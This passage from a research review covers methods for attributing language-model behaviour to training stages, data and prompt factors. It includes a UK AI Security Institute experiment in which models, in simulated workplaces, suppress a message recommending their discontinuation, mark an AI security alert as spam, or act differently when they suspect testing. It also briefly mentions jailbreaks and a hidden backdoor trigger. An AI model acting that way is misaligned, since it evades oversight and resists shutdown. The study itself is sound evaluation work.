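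The fine-tuning in the experiment may also have been weaker than what developers normally do, which would have limited how much the fine-tuning data could affect the biases. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models still achieved at least 85% of the usual improvement on MMLU, but some of the biases were much weaker. The released Flan-T5 scored 0.86 for status-quo bias and 0.90 for in-group bias (favouring one's own group), while the copies trained on the reduced Flan data averaged 0.19 for both.

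The experiment could not measure the effect of fine-tuning, because all 12 models had been fine-tuned, but the scores of the untuned models suggest that this effect is large. One of the two added biases is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For logically valid arguments, OLMo's score went from 0.04 before its original fine-tuning to −0.32 afterwards, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, the OLMo models still had negative scores on average and the T5 models still had positive ones. The base model seems to have determined the direction of this bias, but the bias hardly showed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore have a large effect even when the choice of fine-tuning data explains almost none of the variance.

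The check on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B avoids some of these problems. It used models that other groups had fully fine-tuned, without LoRA, on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. But there were only six fine-tuned models. Judging by one of the study's other measures of grouping, the base model accounted for about 29% of the variance in their scores, while a random division of so few models into two groups would account for about 20%. The design was also unbalanced, since two of the three Llama2 models were trained on ShareGPT and two of the three Mistral models on Tulu-2. The result is consistent with the main experiment but adds little evidence.

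### Rewriting part of the pretraining data

Swapping base models changes everything about pretraining at once. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, instead changed a small part of the pretraining data and kept the rest. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for which the original data and many intermediate checkpoints are public. Their method has three stages:

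1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour at some checkpoint.
2. Find documents that may be responsible in the data the model read just before that checkpoint.
3. Edit or replace those documents, return to the previous checkpoint, and repeat that stretch of training with everything else in the same order.

The first experiment concerned simple facts, such as the capital of France. Earlier studies had found that models tend to know a fact if its two terms ("Paris" and "France") often occur in the same documents. That correlation could have other causes, since well-known facts differ from obscure ones in many ways. Nadkarni and colleagues chose facts that the model had just learned and replaced the documents that mentioned both terms. These made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in that stretch of training.

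Accuracy fell, so these documents helped the model learn the facts. But accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would get by always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned *either* term stopped the model from learning the facts at all, but this required changing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case. In the opposite experiment, moving documents with both terms to an earlier stretch of training made the model learn the facts sooner, though not all of them.

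For exam questions without two obvious terms, the team used a search method that scores documents by the words they share with the question and its answer. They replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question. The table shows the percentage of the chosen questions that the models then answered correctly.

| Test | Model size | Original data | Documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 |
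| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 |
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8 | 76.0 |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 |

The column for the original data is a control. The researchers chose questions that the first training run had answered correctly, so that run's accuracy on them was 100% by definition. When they repeated the run on the same data, accuracy was only 78% to 90%. Some of the original answers must have been lucky, so comparing the edited runs with 100% would have exaggerated the effect of the documents. Across three repeats on unchanged data, the standard deviation was as high as 5 points, even though the starting weights and data order were also identical. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this variation to the way training is divided among many processors.

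These experiments measure what a set of documents adds when all the other data are present, so the drop in accuracy resembles a last-in share. If other documents teach the same fact, removing one set will have little effect, even if that set alone would have been enough. The search methods were also imprecise. GPT-5 judged samples of the selected documents and found that between 10% and 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the method. The replaced documents may therefore include many irrelevant ones and miss some that mattered.

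The researchers also tested for a social bias by measuring whether the models were better at working out who a pronoun refers to when its gender matched the stereotype for that person's job. In documents that mentioned the relevant jobs, they changed male pronouns to female ones, or the reverse. The edits affected less than 1% of the text but reduced the bias in both models, whether it had favoured men or women. The rest of each document stayed the same, so the reduction can be traced to an unusually specific cause, the gender of the pronouns.

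All the edits came very early in pretraining. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each one covered 150 training steps, and the last ended at step 3,150. The experiments don't show how much of an early change would last through the rest of pretraining and then fine-tuning. To find out, a lab would have to repeat all the later training or rely on an estimate that avoids retraining.

### Observing a data property and setting it

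The results on facts support the earlier correlational studies, at least in the direction of the effect. But a correlation between the amount of relevant data and a model's performance can suggest the wrong direction. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial languages simple enough for the researchers to know every cause.

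Each language comes from a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that moves at random among a fixed set of states and writes a symbol at each move. A neural network trains on strings from the automaton to learn its probabilities. Each task is to learn what the automaton does in a particular state or when it writes a particular symbol. The researchers wanted to know how performance on a task depends on how often it occurs in the training data.

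In their causal graph, the automaton affects the data, the data affect the trained network, and both the network and the automaton affect the measured performance. The automaton is a common cause, because it determines how often a task occurs and also how hard the task is to learn. Let M be the error, a the automaton, and n the number of times the task occurs. Sorting existing datasets by n gives

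observed error = Σ E[M | a, n] × P(a | n)

where the sum runs over all automata. Setting n gives

causal error = Σ E[M | a, n] × P(a)

The formulas differ only in the last term. Among datasets that happen to contain few examples of a task, automata that rarely produce it are overrepresented. If the experimenter sets the number of examples instead, every automaton keeps its original weight.

Suppose that half of the automata are easy to learn and half are hard. More examples reduce the error from 1 to 0.5 for the easy ones and from 5 to 4 for the hard ones. But 90% of the datasets with few examples come from easy automata, and 90% of those with many examples come from hard ones. The average observed error is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 with few examples and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.65 with many, so more data appears to make learning worse. If the experimenter instead sets the number of examples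 regardless of difficulty, the average error falls from 3 with few examples to 2.25 with many.

The researchers needed datasets in which a task occurs exactly n times. Generating datasets at random until one has the right count would take far too long for unusual counts, so they devised an algorithm that tracks how many occurrences are still needed and adjusts the probability of each move accordingly. This keeps the data otherwise typical of the automaton.

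In one experiment, they generated 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, and set the counts for 97 of them. When they set how often a symbol occurred, the error fell as the count rose. When they only observed the count, the error rose until around 250 occurrences and then fell. It rose at first because, as in the invented numbers above, datasets with very few occurrences came mainly from automata that were easier to learn.

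Differences between automata did not fully explain the gap between observed and causal errors. In another experiment, the team used a single 40-state automaton and varied only the probabilities of its moves, with 400 versions for the observed curves and 10 for the causal ones. At low counts, the observed and causal errors still differed by a factor of about ten or more for some states.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues could do this because they could count every occurrence of a task exactly, which nobody can do for a task such as reasoning in ordinary text. Their networks were also small and of a fixed size. The experiments therefore show that a correlation can mislead, but not how often it does so with real language models. They also rule out a simple correction, because the gap between the observed and causal curves varied across states of the same 40-state automaton. The curves ran almost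 parallel for one state and met at high counts for another. For others, the observed curve stayed flat or rose while the causal curve fell steeply.

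## Estimating the effect of a training stage without retraining

Retraining a model without one of its stages measures that stage's effect directly, but it requires repeating all the later training. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the effect from records of the original training run, and call their estimate the Accountability Attribution Score. The hypothetical model without the stage still goes through all the later updates with the same data. Their behaviour score is the log-likelihood of the correct answer to a test case, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer, so a positive effect means the stage helped.

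### Carrying a change through later updates

Training consists of many small updates. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates a gradient, which is the slope of the model's error with respect to each weight, and moves the weights downhill. Three settings affect the move. The learning rate η sets its size, momentum μ keeps part of the previous move going, and weight decay λ pulls every weight towards zero. For a single weight θ with gradient g and velocity v (the running record of its recent moves), one update is

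v′ = μv + g + λθ

θ′ = θ − ηv′

If one update had not happened, the weight and its velocity would both have been different immediately afterwards, and these differences would have affected every later update. Call them Δθ and Δv. The next update turns them into

Δθ′ = [1 − η(h + λ)]Δθ − ημΔv

Δv′ = (h + λ)Δθ + μΔv

where h is the curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the weight changes. The four coefficients form a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of all the later updates carries the differences forward to the end of training. The final step is to multiply the remaining difference in the weight by the gradient of the behaviour score, which is the change in the score per unit of weight.

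Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, momentum is 0.5, curvature is 2 and there is no weight decay. One update raises a weight by 1 and changes its velocity by −10. After the next update, the difference in the weight is 0.8 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.3, because momentum continues the move. The following two updates reduce the difference to 1.19 and then 0.90, as the gradient pulls the weight back. If training ends there and each unit of weight raises the behaviour score by 0.2, the estimated effect of the original update is 0.18.

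The score for a stage is the sum of the estimates for its updates. The change each update leaves in the final weights does not depend on the test case, so an auditor can calculate it once and reuse it for any number of tests.

In a real model, the gradient for each weight depends on the values of the other weights, so the matrix for a model with a million weights would have 4 trillion entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest shortcuts, such as treating each layer separately or including only the last layer, but these ignore some of the interactions between weights. The method also needs a record of the weights, velocities and settings during training, which developers rarely publish. Its formulas apply to a simple training algorithm with momentum, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which also adjusts the step size for each weight.

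### Comparison with real retraining

The first tests used a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Zhang and colleagues removed every 4 from the training images and then inserted a single 4 at one update. That update's score was high and positive for recognising 4s, slightly negative for 9s, which look similar, and near zero for 2s. In another test, they mislabelled five consecutive batches, and those updates had negative scores. They also trained a network in three stages, first on upright images, then on images rotated by 45 degrees, and finally on images rotated by 90 degrees. Each stage had its largest positive effect on test images with the same rotation.

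They then retrained the networks without the stage and compared the real effects with the estimates. The correlation averaged 0.946 across test images. It was 0.942 for a comparison method adapted from data value embedding, which Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) describe in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. Data value embedding estimates how a model would have differed if one training example had been missing from one update. It also carries a change forward using curvature and the learning rate, but its formula leaves out momentum and weight decay. Zhang and colleagues adapted it by adding up the effects of all the examples in a stage.

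The next three tests used more realistic data and larger networks, each trained in three stages. The CelebA task was to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. The CivilComments task was to detect toxic public comments with a fine-tuned Gemma 3 language model. The X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart, with training images from the United States, then Spain, then Vietnam. The table shows how closely the estimates correlated with the results of retraining.

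| Data | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Accountability score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CelebA | Data value embedding | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| CivilComments | Accountability score | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CivilComments | Data value embedding | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | Accountability score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Chest X-rays | Data value embedding | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

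The accountability score did better in eight of the nine comparisons. However, these correlations compare test cases within one stage, so they show that the score can identify which photographs or comments a stage helped with most, but they don't show whether it gets the size of the effect right. A score that was always half the true effect would still correlate perfectly with it. An auditor needs the sizes to know which of two stages did more harm, so this evidence is weaker than it looks for assigning blame.

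Another test comes closer to answering that question. In CelebA, hair colour correlates with gender, so a network can learn to use gender as a cue for blonde hair. In CivilComments, words for religious and other identities correlate with toxicity. Zhang and colleagues divided a training run into ten stages and estimated how much each one had taught the model to predict the cue. They then retrained the model without the stages that had the highest or lowest estimates. For CelebA, skipping the two stages with the highest estimates lowered the log-likelihood of the cue by 0.113, which makes its probability 11% lower. Skipping the stage with the lowest estimate raised the log-likelihood by 0.086, which makes the probability 9% higher. The results for CivilComments went in the same directions. Less training alone might explain the fall, but it would not explain the rise after skipping a different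 stage.

The method is less useful when the cause is spread evenly through training. Zhang and colleagues added images to a training set so that a network would learn to give a certain wrong answer whenever it saw a hidden trigger. The scores clearly identified the batches containing these images when there were only a few such batches, but could not separate harmful batches from harmless ones when every batch contained some.

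Nobody has shown that the method works on very large models, and Zhang and colleagues describe this as an open question. The largest model in the tests of computing time had 410 million weights, and the researchers trained only 788,000 weights they had added to it. Recording the necessary information made this training 7% to 10% slower, and calculating the scores afterwards took about one and a half times as long as the training. When the researchers trained all the weights of image networks, recording made training three to six times slower.

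### Why early stages are hardest to attribute

The estimate assumes that the actual and skipped runs stay close enough for the curvature measured in the actual run to apply to both. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error:

error ≤ ½ L D² exp(2ηΛn)

Here n is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training, and D is the total size of the stage's updates. η is the highest learning rate, and Λ measures how strongly training magnifies small differences. L is larger when the curvature or the slope of the behaviour score changes quickly, and it can also grow in proportion to n.

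The exponential makes the effects of early stages much harder to estimate than those of late ones. If 2ηΛ is 0.002, the exponential multiplies the limit on the error by about 7 when 1,000 updates remain and by about 485 million when 10,000 remain. A limit that large is too loose to be useful, although the actual error may be far smaller.

Other experiments suggest the exponential is too pessimistic, but that early training is unstable. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied partly trained networks, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Very early in training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions. This sensitivity faded quickly, and the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially. Pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones, though extra pretraining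 sometimes made language models less stable. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also found that tiny changes had large consequences only in an early phase. For data value embedding, Wang and colleagues derive a limit that does not grow with the number of updates, provided the learning rate falls in a certain way during training and is lower for longer runs.

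Instability is a problem even for an auditor who can retrain the model. Skipping a very early stage has some of the same effects as changing the random seed, so the difference between one run with the stage and one without it is partly due to chance. An average over several seeds would be more informative, but it can't be calculated from the record of a single run.

The effect of the last stage can be measured directly, because the model without it is the checkpoint saved before it began. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used such a comparison to study how easily a hint in the prompt sways a model's answer, and found that the final stage of reinforcement learning made models easier to sway in 12 of 13 tests. According to the error limit, the accountability score is most reliable for late stages, which take little compute to measure directly. However, its X-ray correlation was lowest, at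 0.74, for the last stage. No training followed that stage, so the error must have come from its own 40 updates or from the final multiplication by the gradient.

### Why stage effects need not add up

Suppose a base model breaks rules in 80% of tests, and a developer gives it two stages of safety training that each halve the rate. The rate falls to 40% and then to 20%. If the developer had skipped only one stage, the rate would have ended at 40%, so each stage has an effect of −20 percentage points. These effects add up to −40 points, but skipping both stages would have left the rate at 80%, so their joint effect is −60 points.

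| | First stage | Second stage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate during the stage | −40 | −20 | −60 |
| Stage effect | −20 | −20 | −40 |

The first stage lowered the rate by 40 points while it ran, but the final rate would have been only 20 points higher without it, because the second stage would have had more rule-breaking to remove. The changes during the stages always add up to the total change, but only the last stage's change equals the difference that leaving out the stage would have made to the final rate.

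Wang and colleagues give a similar example for individual documents. A text about quantum computing used early in training has less influence on the final model when many similar texts follow it, because the model could learn the same things from the later texts.

Stages can also strengthen each other. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Mid-training on about 27 billion tokens followed by reinforcement learning raised the average score on six reasoning tests from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Reinforcement learning without mid-training was much less effective for most models, and their scores on a difficult mathematics competition stayed near zero. Skipping mid-training would therefore lose both its own benefit and most of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

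In such a case, the stage effects add up to more than the total gain. Suppose two stages together raise a score from 10 to 35, while the first alone would raise it to 20 and the second alone to 12. The effect of the first stage is 35 − 12 = 23, and the effect of the second is 35 − 20 = 15. These sum to 38, but the total gain is 25.

The same two training stages may strengthen each other in one model and teach much the same skills in another. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how many hard problems the pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning helped most when the data contained some, raising the share of even harder problems that the model could solve within 128 attempts by more than 22 percentage points. It added little when pretraining had already covered the skills thoroughly.

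The accountability score cannot represent these interactions, because it estimates the effect of each update with all the others in place and then adds the estimates. If each stage in the safety training example were a single update, the score would correctly be −20 for each stage, but it would be −40 for the two together, when the true joint effect is −60.

This error can also occur within one stage. If the two halvings were successive updates in a single stage, the score would be −40 and the true effect −60. The error limit does not cover this case. It is zero here because halving a rate is linear and the limit counts only errors from nonlinearity. The proof concerns a slightly different calculation, which takes the whole change that a stage made and carries it through the later stages only. That calculation gives the correct −60, so it seems a better choice for stages with many updates.

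### Splitting a model's hidden states

An auditor may also want to know how much fine-tuning contributed to one particular response. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) proposes a measure called Tuning Contribution, which uses the model's hidden states. These are lists of numbers that the model computes for each token. Each layer computes an update from the hidden state and adds it to that state.

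Nuti and colleagues split what each layer adds into two parts. They feed the fine-tuned model's hidden state into the corresponding layer of the pretrained model, and its output is the pretraining part. The fine-tuning part is the difference between the fine-tuned layer's output and this. If P and F are the sums of the two parts over all layers, taken at the last token of the prompt, then

Tuning Contribution = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

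where ‖ ‖ means the sum of the absolute values of the numbers. The result is between 0 and 1, and the calculation takes about as much computing as running the prompt through both models.

The measure was higher for chat messages than for ordinary web text. In eight of nine models, a random chat message scored higher than a random piece of web text at least 89% of the time. Values fell when prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round safety training. In Llama 2 13B, successful jailbreak prompts scored lower than unsuccessful ones 87% of the time. Translating harmful requests into languages that are rare online lowered the values in most models, but in Gemma 7B, requests in Japanese usually scored lower than those in Swahili or Malayalam, which are much rarer online.

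The researchers also multiplied the fine-tuning part by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 as a model ran. Raising the fine-tuning part by 25% in Llama 2 13B increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Because this is an intervention, it shows that the fine-tuning part affects behaviour. A factor of 0 would give exactly the pretrained model and a factor of 1 gives the fine-tuned model, so the difference in their behaviour is the stage effect of fine-tuning.

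The Tuning Contribution is not itself the effect of a training stage. Suppose, for example, that the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0. In the pretrained model, layer 1 adds 1 and layer 2 doubles the result, which gives 2. Fine-tuning changes only layer 1, which now adds 3, so the final state is 6.

- In layer 1, the pretraining part is 1 and the fine-tuning part is 2.
- In layer 2, the pretraining part is 3 and the fine-tuning part is 0.

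The Tuning Contribution is 2/6, or 33%, but fine-tuning changed the final state from 2 to 6, a difference of 4. The pretraining part includes 2 units that would not exist without fine-tuning, because the unchanged second layer doubled what the changed first layer had added. The label "pretraining" therefore describes which layer function produced the numbers, not which training stage caused them.

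A small fine-tuning part does limit how much fine-tuning can have changed the final hidden state. Nuti and colleagues prove that the difference between the two models' final states cannot exceed

L × A × (1 + B)ᴸ × β / (1 − β)

where L is the number of layers, A is the most that a pretrained layer can add, and B measures how sensitive those layers are to changes in their input. β is the highest value that the fine-tuning part's share reaches at any point in the network. As with training updates, the limit can grow exponentially, in this case with the number of layers.

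A large fine-tuning part does not imply a large effect on the answer, because later layers can cancel what earlier ones added. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing more and more examples of refused questions. The Tuning Contribution initially rose, while the difference between the final states of the base and fine-tuned models fell. Anyone with both models can measure the effect of fine-tuning on an answer by giving them the same prompt. The Tuning Contribution is more useful for finding prompts on which fine-tuning's changes are unusually active or inactive inside the network.

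### Dividing an output among weights, data and steps

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, divide a model's output much more finely, among its weights, its training examples and its training steps. At each step, they multiply the change in every weight by the output's average sensitivity to that weight as it moves from its old value to its new one. The products add up exactly to the change in the output during that step. Training examples and weight decay jointly caused the change in the weights, so the method can divide it among them. Adding up all the steps gives

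final output = initial output − Σₖ Σₛ aₛ · bₛₖ − Σₛ aₛ · rₛ

where aₛ is the output's average sensitivity to the weights during step s. bₛₖ is the contribution of training example k to the move at that step, including any that momentum carries over from earlier steps, and rₛ is the contribution of weight decay. Each product is itself a sum over weights, so an analyst can add up the pieces for one layer, one group of examples or one period of training. Unlike the accountability score, the formula covers AdamW.

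When Eichin and colleagues averaged the sensitivity over 100 points within each step, the pieces added up to every prediction of three small networks. With 10 points, they added up to 75% of one network's predictions. The scores can also be used to identify important weights. Eichin and colleagues deleted 70% to 99% of the weights in an image network, starting with those that had the lowest scores. The resulting network was about as accurate as one produced by an established method that retrains the network between deletions.

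One case study examined a small network that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It answered almost all the training questions correctly by step 800, but reached full accuracy on new questions only at step 1,939. The scores suggested that the middle layers learned a general procedure first, and that the input and output layers then adjusted to it. Eichin and colleagues tested this by putting the trained middle layers into a network whose other weights were random, which then learned to answer new questions within 200 steps. The transplant is stronger evidence than the scores because it is an experiment.

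They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 37 saved checkpoints and a simulated batch of training data at each one. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from changes in the layers that process each token separately. After that, more came from the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

The pieces describe the training run that actually happened, and those for one stage add up to the change in the output during that stage. In the safety training example, the sums would be −40 points for the first stage and −20 for the second. These correctly total −60, but they do not give the effect of skipping the first stage. The pieces also differ from intrinsic contributions, which credit an early cause with the differences that later causes inherit from it. If the first stage changed how the model responded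 to the second, ExPLAIND would count the result under the second.

Eichin and colleagues state that they did not design the method to give causal explanations, and in their own test its scores predicted the results of retraining poorly. They trained image networks on random halves of a dataset and checked whether the scores of the included examples predicted the new networks' outputs. The correlation was only 0.06, compared with 0.05 for two established methods. They note that this test concerns the average result of many training runs, whereas their scores describe a single run. Even so, a developer who removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained could not rely on the scores to predict how the behaviour would change.

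## Measuring what prompts contribute with randomised factors

Prompts are the easiest upstream factor to vary, and a tester can also choose which of their features occur together. Someone who writes a dramatic scenario by hand might always combine a threat to the AI with a conflict over its goals, making the two effects impossible to separate. If a program draws each feature independently at random, the features are uncorrelated and there is no covariance term to divide, as with prompt pressure in the invented example.

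### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, April 2026) reports a large experiment with this design from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The experiment studied "unsanctioned" behaviour, in which a model acts on its own initiative against norms or what people intended. The researchers built 11 simulated workplace environments, each giving the model a task and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it filters email and can mark a security alert about an AI as spam. A second language model judged each run against a written description of the behaviour.

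The researchers varied 12 factors. They called six of them strategic because these affect whether misbehaving would help an AI achieve a goal. The other six do not change this incentive. The distinction comes from the theory of instrumental convergence, which predicts that intelligent agents with almost any goal will also pursue certain sub-goals, such as their own survival.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
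|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the AI a goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| Whether the AI's goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions about acting independently or consulting people |
| Whether the AI faces replacement or restriction | Instructions about how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misbehaving would have the intended effect | Date of the scenario |
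| Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

Each factor had between two and eight possible values, and the program drew each factor's value independently in every run. The team collected 628,653 runs from 23 language models. The judge classified 21% of the runs as unsanctioned, but this rate is weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers had designed the environments to produce it.

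### What an odds ratio means

The behaviour score here is 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it does not, so the researchers used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an event. Odds of 1:4 mean one run with the behaviour for every four without it, which is a rate of 20%. The equation is

odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

where b sets the baseline for a particular model and environment, and each c is a number that depends on the value of one factor. The numbers add inside the exponential, so each factor multiplies the odds. Raising one of them by 0.69 doubles the odds, which is an odds ratio of 2:1.

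Doubling the odds moves a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 5% to about 10%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% (an odds ratio of about 5.2) seems a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54% (about 1.2), although both are four points.

They estimated the coefficients by Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible values and revise it using the data. Before seeing any runs, they gave each factor's coefficients a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This assumption keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when a model hardly ever misbehaves, but the estimates for such a model then partly reflect the assumption.

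### Deriving the strategic share

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers needed a measure similar to explained variance that works for a yes-or-no outcome. They used the log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all runs, of the logarithm of the probability that the regression gave to what the model actually did. A regression that fits better has a higher log-likelihood.

They fitted four regressions for each language model and called the log-likelihoods A, B, C and D (this D has nothing to do with the pretraining data in the invented example):

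- A uses the six strategic factors
- B uses the six non-strategic factors
- C uses all 12
- D uses none, only the baselines

Subtracting D from each of the others gives the improvements A′, B′ and C′. The two groups of factors are then the players in a Shapley calculation with only two orders of entry. If the strategic factors enter first, they add A′. If they enter second, they add C′ − B′. The average of the two is (A′ + C′ − B′)/2, and dividing by the total improvement C′ gives the published score:

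strategic share = (A′ − B′ + C′) / (2C′)

The averaging probably changes little here, although this is an inference from the design, not a reported result. In a linear regression, a factor that is independent of the others explains the same amount whether it enters first or last. In logistic regression, this is only approximately true. Suppose one strategic and one non-strategic factor each multiply the odds by 4, and each is present at random in half the runs. If the rate is 5% with neither factor, it is 17% with one and 46% with both. The strategic factor then accounts for 48% of the total improvement if it enters first and 52% if it enters second. By contrast, the share attributed to pretraining data in the invented example was 0.55 or 0.16, depending on the order.

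In one check, fitting the strategic and non-strategic factors separately gave each group nearly the same importance as fitting all 12 together, which supports this inference.

The score is also slightly biased towards the non-strategic factors, which have 34 possible values between them, compared with 19 for the strategic ones. More values mean more coefficients in the regression, and extra coefficients improve the fit even if the factors have no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues noticed this late in the project and estimate that correcting it would slightly raise most models' strategic shares, with larger changes for models on which the evidence is weak.

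### What the experiment found

Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained part on average, and for 30% to 70% in most models. These figures exclude six of the 23 models, for which there was too little evidence. The researchers divided the models into four groups by capability and found no clear trend in the strategic share.

Among the individual factors, goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, and instructions about independence had the largest effects. According to UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, goal instructions and goal conflict each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, depending on the capability group.

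The team fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 combinations of model and environment to see how consistent the effects were. Of the significant effects of goal instructions and goal conflict, 92% were in the expected direction, towards more unsanctioned behaviour. This consistency would be surprising if the effects were quirks of a few models or scenarios. The effects of threats and claims about private reasoning were less consistent, and those of human oversight were less consistent still.

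Whether misbehaving would work made little difference. The researchers take this as some evidence that the models respond more to prominent features of the story than to the consequences of their actions. They add that the models may have missed the relevant detail. In some environments, it was only a line in the instructions or a calendar entry, while the goal conflict filled several paragraphs.

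The apparent rise in sensitivity to goal conflict among more capable models depends heavily on one environment. In it, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of runs, and the recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict. But they often held back to ask the user for clarification, which could be a sensible response to a dispute inside the company. When the researchers excluded this environment and three others where the behaviour could be defended in a similar way, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller in the two most capable groups, and the strategic share in those groups fell substantially. The figure of "about half" for recent models therefore depends partly on cases that may not be misbehaviour.

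### How the test design affects the share

The researchers made some values of a factor more likely than others in order to make unsanctioned behaviour more common. A goal instruction was present in 89% of runs, goal conflict in 75%, and each of the three instructions against unwanted or misaligned behaviour in only 5%. These probabilities also affect the shares, which is consistent with Lewontin's argument about local populations. If a factor has two values and a small effect, its contribution is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of runs in which it is present. For a goal instruction this is 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.098, compared with 0.25 if it were present in half of the runs, so the same instruction with the same effect on every model could have contributed about two and a half times as much.

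Equal probabilities would not have solved the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that no choice of probabilities is canonical, because even a uniform distribution depends on which options the experimenter included. UK AISI similarly calls the split between the two groups "somewhat arbitrary", because a different selection of factors might have produced a different split.

In the first versions of the environments, the models typically didn't misbehave at all, so the team rewrote the scenarios until they did. This can create false effects. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat. The rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher selected wording that happened to work with the threat present. To reduce this problem, the team tested its changes on random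 combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This protects the comparison between factors, but the scenarios are still unusual, so the results may not apply to everyday use.

Some models also expressed a belief or suspicion that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of the transcripts that the researchers checked, and in 69% of those from one environment. Goal conflict and threats made such remarks more likely in the Claude 4.5 models, with odds ratios of 2:1 or less. Part of goal conflict's effect on behaviour could therefore be indirect, through the suspicion of being tested. The researchers considered estimating how suspicion affects behaviour, but their data did not provide strong evidence.

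The "explained part" is also smaller than it may sound. A language model that chooses its words at random can behave differently in two identical runs, and no regression on the prompt can predict that difference. To measure how much was predictable, the team ran a sample of prompts 30 times each for a few pairs of model and environment. They also added details of each environment to the regression, such as which of eight goals the AI had. On average, this richer regression captured only about half of the predictable uncertainty, and the one with 12 factors often captured much less. If the strategic factors account for half of what the regression explains, they may account for a quarter or less of what a perfect predictor could explain.

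Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear whether a share of half is high or low. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the team, says existing demonstrations already show that models sometimes do things their developers clearly did not intend. It is harder to tell whether they do so because they reason about how to achieve their goals or for some other reason, such as playing a role. These explanations can predict the same response to goal conflict, so a share cannot distinguish them. To make the result easier to interpret, the post proposes building explicit models of how an AI makes decisions and judging them by how well they predict behaviour in new environments.

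### When prompt features interact

The institute's regression includes only main effects, so it assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors. The team checked whether the effectiveness of misbehaving mattered more when the AI had a goal, when nobody was watching, or when the AI was given particular reasoning instructions. It found no significant interactions and did not investigate further, partly because interactions are harder to estimate and seemed likely to be smaller than the main effects.

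That expectation does not hold everywhere. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) used a full factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors' values. They varied the required output format, the persona assigned to the model, and the urgency of the request, with three values for each. This gave 27 versions of each of 164 programming problems, which they ran on five OpenAI models.

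They defined an interaction as the actual score minus the score they would predict by adding the separate effects. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with none of the three constraints. Their figures imply that asking for the answer in JSON, a structured data format, raised this by 5.5 points. Moderate urgency raised it by 8.5, and an expert persona lowered it by 2.4. The prediction for all three together is therefore

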